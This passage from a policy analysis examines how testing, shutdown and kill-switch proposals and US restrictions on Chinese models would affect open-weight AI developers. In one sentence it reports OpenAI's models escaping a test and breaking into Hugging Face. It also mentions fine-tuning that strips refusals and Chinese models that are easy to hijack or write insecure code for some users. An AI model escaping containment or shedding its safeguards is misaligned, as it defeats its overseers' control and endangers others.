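The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, alongside adding a feature or enabling fine-tuning. A company that first sells access to a frontier model and later publishes the weights, as Meta planned to do with Muse Spark 1.2, would need a new transparency report if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so it may do the work twice. That seems reasonable, because safeguards that depend on monitoring users fail once anyone can run the model privately. The extra work also adds little to the cost of a model that took more than $100 million to train.

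The largest difference is how safety measures are judged. Under the three state laws, a company writes its own safety framework and the state penalises it for not following that framework. An open-weight developer can base its framework on measures that don't depend on controlling the model after download, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or withholding a model that fails a test. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company had taken those measures, but not whether monitoring users would have been safer.

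Complying with the EU's systemic-risk duties and getting the federal verifier's approval both depend on whether the developer has reduced the risk enough. An open company has fewer ways to do this than a closed company with the same model. The federal standard partly compensates by weighing a model's expected benefits as well as its risks, and the benefits of free adaptation and private use would count in an open model's favour. But a verifier must report within seven days if a newly discovered ability means that the earlier approval no longer holds. A closed company can respond that week by blocking the relevant requests, whereas an open company can change only the copies it hosts and the next version it releases.

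## Pre-release testing, approval and shutdown duties

Audits and incident reports mostly leave the decision to release a model with its developer. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving the government a standing power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to worldwide revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI czar until March 2026, replies that such approval would create a queue and protect the companies already in the lead. Open-weight developers face a more specific problem because their model can fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes.

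### From submission to release

No federal law requires a safety test before release. The closest equivalent is a voluntary programme that Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. A mandatory test would probably follow similar steps.

Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA design a classified benchmark of hacking ability to help decide which models are capable enough to need testing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The NSA's director, who runs an intelligence agency rather than a civilian standards body, makes the final decision on which models qualify (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

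Testers might ask the model to find an unknown flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. For biology, they might compare how far people get in planning a dangerous experiment with and without the model's help. The benchmark in Trump's order covers only cyber abilities. Anthropic would add biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

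A developer that fails the voluntary test faces no formal penalty. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block the release until the developer fixed the problem. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would create a similar power and let companies challenge a refusal in federal court, according to Reuters reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

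Officials can also ask for a partial release. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved. Open-weight releases can't be limited this way, because a model whose files went only to a few trusted hospitals under contract would not be open.

### One limit, two results

A hypothetical regulator tests models on 100 tasks that would help somebody make a biological weapon, and approves those that complete 5 or fewer. One model completes 60 with its safeguards off. Training it to refuse dangerous requests prevents 95% of those completions, leaving 3. If the developer keeps the weights private and sells access, it can also add a filter that checks every request and answer. The filter catches 90% of the remaining completions, leaving an average of 0.3 tasks completed.

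| What the regulator tests | Tasks completed, closed release | Tasks completed, open release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as released | 0.3 | 3 | Both pass |
| The model as a user could modify it | 0.3 | 60 | Only the closed release passes |
| The model with all safeguards off | 60 | 60 | Both fail |

The weights are identical in every case. Testing the model as released ignores how someone could modify a downloaded copy for a few hundred dollars. Testing it with all safeguards off treats both developers alike, but keeps a closed model off the market even if almost nobody could misuse it. A regulator who wants to measure the actual danger will therefore test what users could do with each release, and the limit of 5 tasks then blocks the open release and allows the closed one. SB 1047 might have worked the same way.

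The figure of 0.3 favors the closed developer because it holds only if nobody finds a reliable way around the filter and nobody steals the weights. If the developer sells fine-tuning, testers should also try using it to remove the safeguards, as researchers did with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. A thorough test would narrow the gap between the two releases but probably not close it, because the closed developer can also suspend accounts and repair the filter after an attack.

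Whether the open model passes depends on how much effort the testers assume an attacker will make. Fine-tuning for $200 removes refusals but teaches the model little. An attacker with $1 million and a collection of laboratory records could add new knowledge, and almost any strong model would fail if the assumed budget were large enough. A law that lets testers choose that budget gives them a lot of power over open releases.

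An open-weight developer can pass the test by making the underlying model less dangerous. For example, it could remove papers on dangerous viruses from the training data. If the modified model then completes only 4 tasks, the developer can publish it, though the model will also be worse at legitimate virology. This works less well for hacking, because defenders need the same skills as attackers.

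*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a 2023 essay published by the research group fast.ai, made an early version of the objection. It argued that if a law required developers to rule out all misuse, they could comply only by limiting the public to narrow services like ChatGPT, while their own staff kept full access. A limit on serious capabilities is less strict and exempts weaker models, so the objection applies mainly to the strongest open models, which compete most directly with the leading closed models.

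### Duties after release

Legislators also propose duties that begin once people are using a model. The table sorts the common ones by what an open-weight developer can do.

| Can do before release | Can do only on copies it hosts | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model, including after fine-tuning | Watch requests for signs of misuse | Watch people who run their own copies |
| Remove dangerous training data | Suspend a user's account | Cut one of those people off |
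| Give defenders early access so they can prepare | Patch a weakness for every user | Make other people install a patch |
| Write an emergency plan | Slow the service or shut it down | Shut down every copy |
| Keep the original weights and test results | Keep records of use | Confirm that nobody is still running the model |

The wording of a withdrawal duty determines whether an open-weight developer can comply. The developer can take "reasonable steps" to withdraw a model by publishing a corrected version and asking Hugging Face and the big cloud companies to drop the old one, but it cannot "ensure" that the model is gone.

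A legislature could instead place these duties on whoever runs a copy of the model. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can suspend an account as easily as OpenAI can. This approach would cover much of the use of very large models, since few people can run them at home. It would also raise costs for hosts that compete with closed developers on price, and it would not cover an attacker who rents computing power and installs the model himself.

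### Anthropic's position

On 27 July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the company's position on open weights. By then 77 organisations had signed Nvidia's open letter defending open-weight models, according to PPC Land (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Sacks and others had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed business.

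Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because users pay only for the computing power. Officials were then considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. Amodei thought this would miss the people he worried about, since criminals are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his goal.

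His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to an army. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of these risks, since developers can hardly monitor them or keep guardrails on them, and cannot withdraw them.

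Amodei supports three measures:

- **Chips.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- **Distillation.** It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers to within months of the American frontier.
- **Testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass through testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

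He agrees with much of Nvidia's letter, including that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". But he disputes what he takes to be its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology it would help attackers more, because a model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The letter is more guarded than his summary of it, since the signatories conceded that open weights carry risks.

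Amodei's denial is accurate in that he opposes a ban on open weights as a category, but his testing proposal could still stop individual open releases. He wrote that whether open models pose more risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Part of the answer depends on whether the regulator decides, before testing, to examine an open model as released or as others could modify it. Amodei does not say which he prefers, but his point about guardrails suggests the second. In that case, Anthropic could sell access to a model that Meta could not publish. This might be the right result for a very dangerous model, but Anthropic would benefit commercially.

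Two other parts of the statement make this outcome less likely. Amodei hopes that developers can make open weights safer, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules. If a developer could confine dangerous knowledge to one module, it could leave that module out of the release. He also admits that testing would work only if it were global and included China, and he thinks an agreement on this is possible for biological weapons. Without an agreement, an American test could block an American open model while a Chinese model of similar ability remained free to download.

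### Sacks and the queue

Sacks no longer has an official AI post but co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In August 2026 he wrote on X that a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and added that China would not adopt the same constraints. A month later he posted that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down by themselves if their models frightened them (Townhall, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He said they did not need an approval process that replaced product liability, or evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". If they insisted on rules first, he would regard it as "another bid for regulatory capture".

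Whether a queue forms depends on how many models need testing and how many testers there are. An agency with three teams, each spending 30 days on a model, can test 36 models a year. The projections that Crowell & Moring cite imply about 170 new models above 10^26 FLOP between 2027 and 2030, or 57 a year. If all of them needed a test, more than 60 would be waiting after three years, and the next one would wait about 21 months. Five teams would have almost no backlog. So Sacks's prediction is plausible for an underfunded agency with a broad remit, but a higher threshold or more staff would prevent the backlog.

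Some closed developers have already had to wait, even though no law requires a license. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic blocked everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship. Later that month OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for the government's approval, which *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) took as a sign that the policy had spread beyond Anthropic. The delays hurt the two companies that Sacks accuses of seeking protection. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, each week of waiting is expensive because a frontier developer earns back much of its training cost in the few months before rivals catch up.

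Incumbents can still gain from a queue, because an established company keeps selling its previous model while it waits, whereas a start-up with its first model has nothing to sell. Delay matters less to a company that gives models away to sell chips or advertising. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after introducing the model on 16 July. A month's delay would be a nuisance for such developers, but a failed test would prevent them from publishing at all.

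Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and help smaller ones, usually by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. Kahn sided with him, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The example is a good answer to the general claim that regulation kills competition, but it fits open weights poorly, because any competent restaurant can pass a hygiene inspection, while an open-weight developer may be unable to pass a safety test however careful it is.

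The exemptions address Sacks's complaint about policing companies behind the frontier, at least at first. But CNN's *Open vs. closed* reports that experts think open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a fixed capability limit would apply to open developers soon after it applied to the leaders.

His argument about China is stronger for open weights. Axios notes that American regulators cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model. If people can already download a Chinese model with the same dangerous ability, blocking the American one removes a competitor and does little to make the public safer.

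### The White House framework

The Trump administration finished its voluntary testing framework in early August 2026 and discussed it with AI companies at the White House on 4 August. The framework exempted open-weight models. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would submit them for testing. Ramkumar expected this to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX.

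Ramkumar describes the exemption as one for American open models. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt too. CNN's sources also understood the framework to leave out open models in general, "at least for now". All three reports relied on unnamed sources. The administration had not published the framework's text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check the wording.

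The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) stresses that Trump's order does not create a licensing system. But industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem, and they had good reason to think so after the events of June.

The framework therefore puts the burden of testing on closed developers and none of it on open ones, whereas a rule that shut out open competition would do the reverse. If OpenAI waits 30 days to sell a model and Nvidia publishes a similar one at once, Nvidia gains a month. The exemption also gives developers a small reason to publish weights, although few companies would give up the income from a frontier model to avoid a month of review.

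The exemption could also hurt open-weight developers. Banks and hospitals might prefer models that the government has tested, and an open-weight developer outside the programme could not offer one. Nobody has shown that customers have this preference. A legislature or agency could avoid the problem by letting open-weight developers volunteer for the same test.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident. An order would take effect even if the company asked for reconsideration. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for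 violating an emergency order.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is covered only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a system containing one.
- It offers the model to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year.

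The bill also exempts anyone who provides a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* concludes that open models are exempt "three times over". A developer that only publishes weights is exempt because it offers no hosted service, but a company that also sells access to its model could meet every condition for coverage. If Meta opened the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and earned $500 million from its own service, it might have to be able to shut the model down, and the bill does not limit this duty to copies that Meta controls. A court would probably read the duty as limited to those copies, but California's legislators had to amend SB 1047 to settle the same question.

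The rule could also cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting someone else's open model. The company could comply on its own servers, though doing so would cost money.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) raises the concern that the bill is a hasty reaction to one incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. But Rep. Ted Lieu had a draft before OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, since the House text is dated 13 July. The article is more convincing when it quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who fears that companies will meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety. The bill might not apply to the Hugging Face breach, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries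 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes.

Supporters think the duty will help business. In the press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network predicts that developers who can shut down their systems will win customers whom their competitors can't. If he is right, closed developers will have this advantage over open ones whether or not Congress passes the bill.

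### If the exemptions end

Neither the framework nor the current version of the Kill Switch Act supports the claim that federal testing and shutdown duties are shutting out open-weight developers. Advocates can still argue that the exemptions may not last. The White House can change the unpublished framework without telling the public. The Kill Switch Act would direct Homeland Security to rewrite the definitions of a covered company and a covered model within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The department would have to consider the burden on small businesses and how developers make weights available, but the bill does not specify whether the second factor should count for or against coverage.

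Officials could therefore remove the condition about hosted services without another vote in Congress. An open-weight developer would then be unable to comply and could face fines of $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. The developer could ask a court to strike down the rule on the grounds that compliance is impossible. Mowshowitz doubts that the bill adds much danger, because a government that wanted to suppress open models could already use other powers. In June, the Commerce Department showed how quickly it could make a company withdraw a model. But a hostile administration could use a standing rule more easily than an improvised order, and a developer would have much more trouble waiting for it to end.

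Congress may also pass a testing law without an exemption. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Lieu, since chosen as House Democratic caucus chair, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He also wants the House to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress begins in January. S. 2938, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, counts releasing an open-source system as deploying it, so the bill's duties would apply directly to publication.

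Ramaswamy and Perault's point that a proposed law can discourage open releases applies here too, though more to some developers than others. Suppose a company can train a model for $100 million and expects to gain $130 million by publishing it. If a failed test would leave it with nothing, it should start only if it thinks the chance of failure is below 23%. If it could instead earn $80 million by selling access after a failed test, it could accept a chance of up to 60%. Fear of failing is therefore most damaging to developers with no closed business to fall back on, such as a laboratory funded by grants or consulting, and less damaging to Meta and Google.

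Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by limiting shutdown duties to copies that a company runs and specifying how much modification of a model testers may assume. It could not promise that every open model will pass the tests. As Mowshowitz argues, no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophic misuse.

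## Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models

American regulators cannot make a Chinese laboratory test a model before publishing it, but they can regulate the Americans who use it. During 2026 the Trump administration considered several ways to do this. Restricting Chinese models would protect American developers from foreign competitors, but it could also shut out the many American companies that build products and models on Chinese weights.

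### Losing an input

Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Anysphere, which SpaceX has since bought, built the Composer 2 model in its Cursor coding tool on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. Chinese models are an input for these companies, as electricity was for the aluminium producers whose supply Alcoa allegedly tried to cut off.

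Suppose a start-up sells a coding assistant for $20 a month. For each customer, it spends $4 on a Chinese model rented from an American host and $10 on everything else, so it keeps $6. If a ban forces it to buy access to a closed model for $12, it loses $2 per customer and has to raise its price or leave the market. If the closed model's developer also sells a coding assistant, the ban brings it a customer and weakens a competitor, even though the start-up never trained a model. The closed model in this example costs three times as much as the Chinese one, but American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to a congressional report described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

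If a Chinese model were restricted, a company that had fine-tuned it would lose its own changes as well as a cheap supplier, because those changes are stored in that model's weights. It would have to repeat the work on another model, and it can't download a closed one. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that proprietary models gave it only limited flexibility. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. According to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

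Some American developers also train their own models on the outputs of Chinese models. Sequoia, an investor in AI companies, gives the start-up Thinking Machines as an example. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. If Chinese models were off limits too, a small American laboratory would have few strong models whose outputs it could use for training.

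An August article in Just Security (2026) argues that Chinese models are displacing American open-weight developers, so a ban might also send those developers customers. But the congressional investigators found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance. Until it has one, many customers who lose access to the Chinese models would go to closed developers instead.

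### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, according to Axios reporting cited in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Advisers who preferred light regulation blocked them. The idea returned after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the 2.8-trillion-parameter model replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard within a day. By 20 July, officials were reportedly considering sanctions, security warnings, procurement rules and liability for American companies that host Chinese models.

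The Little Tech Association responded quickly on behalf of 179 start-ups, writing to the White House on 22 July that companies unable to afford the leading laboratories' prices needed access to foreign open-weight models to stay in business. Nvidia, Meta and others published their more general letter defending open weights two days later.

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, The Straits Times reports. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from architectural changes, not distillation, which leaves open whether Moonshot used any of Claude's outputs.

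The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A later Times report, cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, described weeks of argument among Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. One option was to ban American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese open-weight developers. After Silicon Valley objected, the administration set these plans aside and turned to making American models more competitive. In August it left open-weight models out of its testing framework.

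Both Times reports said that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese models, and the first said they had done so privately. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. OpenAI had not explained how such a framework would work. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times, though Amodei had already written that it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

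The reports and the statements can both be true, depending on which measures the companies asked for. Anthropic publicly supports chip controls and action against distillation, but lobbying to stop American businesses from using Chinese models would contradict Amodei's argument that such a ban doesn't address the real danger. The Times relied on unnamed officials and executives, and The Decoder's accounts of its reporting don't make clear which measures the companies requested.

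By early December the administration had adopted few of the measures officials discussed in July, and its most important new rule concerned computing power.

| Measure | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on using or hosting Chinese models | None announced |
| Sanctions over distillation | None announced |
| Government testing | Open-weight models exempt |
| Official warnings | Joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI in September |
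| Compulsory disclosure by American users | Under discussion in November |
| Limits on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad | In force since 19 November |

### Bans on use and on named models

A ban on use would affect companies such as Airbnb, which would comply and can be inspected. A person with a copy of Kimi K3 on a private server could ignore the ban with little chance of getting caught, and people in other countries could keep using it. In their Lawfare article *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

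The effect of a ban on hosting a Chinese model depends partly on the model's size. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so a user needs at least 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips to hold them. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $26,000 a month. Most users will buy access from a host instead, and a government can tell American hosts to stop offering the model. A company that can afford the chips could still rent them and install K3 itself, unless the cloud provider had to inspect what its customers run. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on one personal computer, so a ban on hosting it would achieve much less.

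Banning named models restricts less of the market, but officials must decide which derivatives to cover. A ban on Kimi that covers every derivative could make Composer 2 illegal and destroy an American company's own work. If the ban covers only the files that Moonshot published, anyone can avoid it by lightly fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Officials could set a threshold between the two, such as the amount of computing used in fine-tuning. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American use of Chinese models jointly with the House select committee on China, warns that derivatives are much harder to trace than equipment because companies can adapt, rename and pass on a model without disclosing its origin.

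### Export controls

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic used such a chokepoint, because Anthropic could switch off its own models. Lawfare calls the order the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The department later reversed it. No government could switch off GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) published under a permissive licence the day after the order and advertised as a model that anyone could run anywhere.

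The United States had earlier chosen not to control published weights. A January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights of certain closed models but, as Gomes explains, exempted published weights because the department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that this exemption gave countries facing American limits a reason to favour open models. The department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

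If a future rule dropped that exemption, it would harm American open-weight developers most. They can't publish weights to Americans alone, so in practice they would need an export licence to publish at all. A closed developer that checked its customers' nationality could keep selling at home while it waited for permission to sell abroad.

Computing power is easier to control, because a developer needs it before it has a model to publish. Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied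 by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for training, that many chips could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in four months but would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Renting smaller amounts from several data centres would not easily avoid the limit, because the rule adds linked sites together and training one model across unlinked sites is difficult.

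Chinese developers expect the rule to hurt them. Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas providers. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, losing all of those providers could lengthen the gap between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027. This outcome is uncertain. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and that the department will decide case by case. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do, and that it will become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's chips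 can replace them.

The rule does not cover weights, and existing models would remain available. But it could reduce the supply of new models to American start-ups more than a ban on use would, because it affects the developer. A start-up that now builds on K3 could keep using it, but its product would fall behind if closed models improved and K4 came late.

### Procurement rules and action against distillation

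Procurement rules are the simplest to enforce, since an agency can write its conditions into a contract. They also leave private customers free to choose, unless the government extends them to everything a contractor does. In 2018, Congress barred agencies from hiring companies that used certain Huawei equipment, even for work unrelated to their government contracts. A similar rule for Chinese AI models would force a software company to choose between using Qwen and selling to the government. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists procurement bans among the tools that Washington already prefers to a general ban.

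Developers of closed models can act against distillation without a new law. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It has since stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. One of The Business Times' sources said safeguards like these were part of the reason Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release. Such safeguards work before a model is trained, but blocking a developer's accounts doesn't affect people who have already downloaded its model's weights.

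The government can punish the developer, but putting it on the Commerce Department's Entity List may not block American access to its models. The list mainly restricts what others may supply to a company. Z.ai is already on it, yet it still publishes weights that Americans can download and offers its models through Amazon's cloud. The department examined listing several Chinese laboratories in 2025. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that this would effectively block American access to their technology, but Z.ai's example suggests otherwise.

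Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding Americans to deal with the company, but Chinese developers that use permissive licences would be the hardest to exclude. Large hosts of Kimi K3 must negotiate terms with Moonshot. Sanctions would prevent this, so those hosts could no longer lawfully offer the model. A permissive licence requires no negotiation, so a host could argue that it wasn't dealing with the developer.

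### Official warnings

A government can also discourage companies from using a model without banning it. In July Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, described a policy of spreading "fear, uncertainty, and doubt". Officials would create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off", but not so much that the big cloud companies stopped serving Chinese models, since start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts. The Decoder presents this as a prediction, but Ball's phrase "happy middle ground" suggests he also approves of the policy, which would benefit OpenAI.

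Suppose a bank would save $2 million a year by using a Chinese model, but would have to spend $50 million if it needed to replace the model in a hurry. If the bank sees a 1% chance each year that its regulator will object, the expected cost is $500,000 a year, and the bank uses the model. If a warning raises that chance to 5%, the expected cost rises to $2.5 million a year, which is more than the savings, so the bank doesn't use it. An American start-up whose product runs on the same model would also lose the bank as a customer. A start-up that sells games has no such regulator and can ignore the warning.

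Warnings are particularly open to Sacks's objection about regulatory capture. An agency that issues a formal rule usually has to publish its reasons and can be challenged in court, but if a bank quietly drops a supplier because of a warning, the supplier has nothing to challenge. Still, a warning about a specific, tested weakness helps buyers choose well, and they may have no other way to learn about it. The force of Sacks's objection depends on whether the agency publishes evidence that a developer can answer.

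The disclosure plan reported in November would work similarly, by requiring companies like Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hope embarrassment would deter companies from using them. Like a ban, the requirement raises the question of how much a derivative must differ from the original model before it no longer counts as Chinese.

### Three grounds and the rules they support

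Officials have cited security, intellectual property and misuse to defend restrictions, often in the same statement. Each reason justifies only some of these measures.

The security argument is that Chinese models could put American users at risk, because a model might contain hidden flaws or its customers might come to depend on a supplier that answers to Beijing. The House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which Chinese models were easier to hijack than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. These are good reasons to keep an untested model out of a power station or a government network, but much weaker reasons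 to stop a start-up from using it to sort restaurant reviews.

Running the model locally removes part of the danger. Just Security concedes that no data then flows to China and nobody in Beijing can alter the service, but it considers this insufficient because the models are so complex. Uren finds the House committees vague about specific risks, and notes that DoorDash already treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. The comparison with Huawei is also limited, because a supplier can't withdraw weights that a customer has downloaded, so the customer depends on the supplier only for the next version.

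The intellectual property argument is about how the developer made the model. If Moonshot took Anthropic's work unlawfully, the natural remedies are damages, sanctions and better protection for Claude. A ban on every Chinese model would also punish developers that took nothing, and Axios reports that advocates fear treating distillation as theft could restrict independently developed models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* accepts that the distillation campaigns are serious but says they do not fully explain the Chinese laboratories' progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent. Stopping distillation entirely would therefore still leave American companies with strong Chinese competitors.

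The misuse argument concerns people who may never have been customers of any AI company. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that one DeepSeek model complied with every test request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. In July, Kimi K3 still trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on hacking tests. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

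These findings support limiting dangerous capabilities in models from every country and trying to get China to adopt the same limit. They do little to support a ban on American use of Chinese models. The House committees describe attacks on South Korean banks that autumn in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A ban that stopped Airbnb from using Qwen would not have protected those banks, and it would deny American defenders some of the models that attackers use.

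### Beijing's control over supply

China may itself restrict the supply of these models. Its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and on 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would require a licence to export a model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard. Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold. The draft would also ban the export of models with strong hacking abilities.

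China's draft export rules exempt technology already in the public domain and promise automatic licences for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. These licences might require only a form, or they might let officials hold back a particular release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies already have to register covered exports while the government considers comments. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is keeping open models available for now but making clear that it can cut off the supply.

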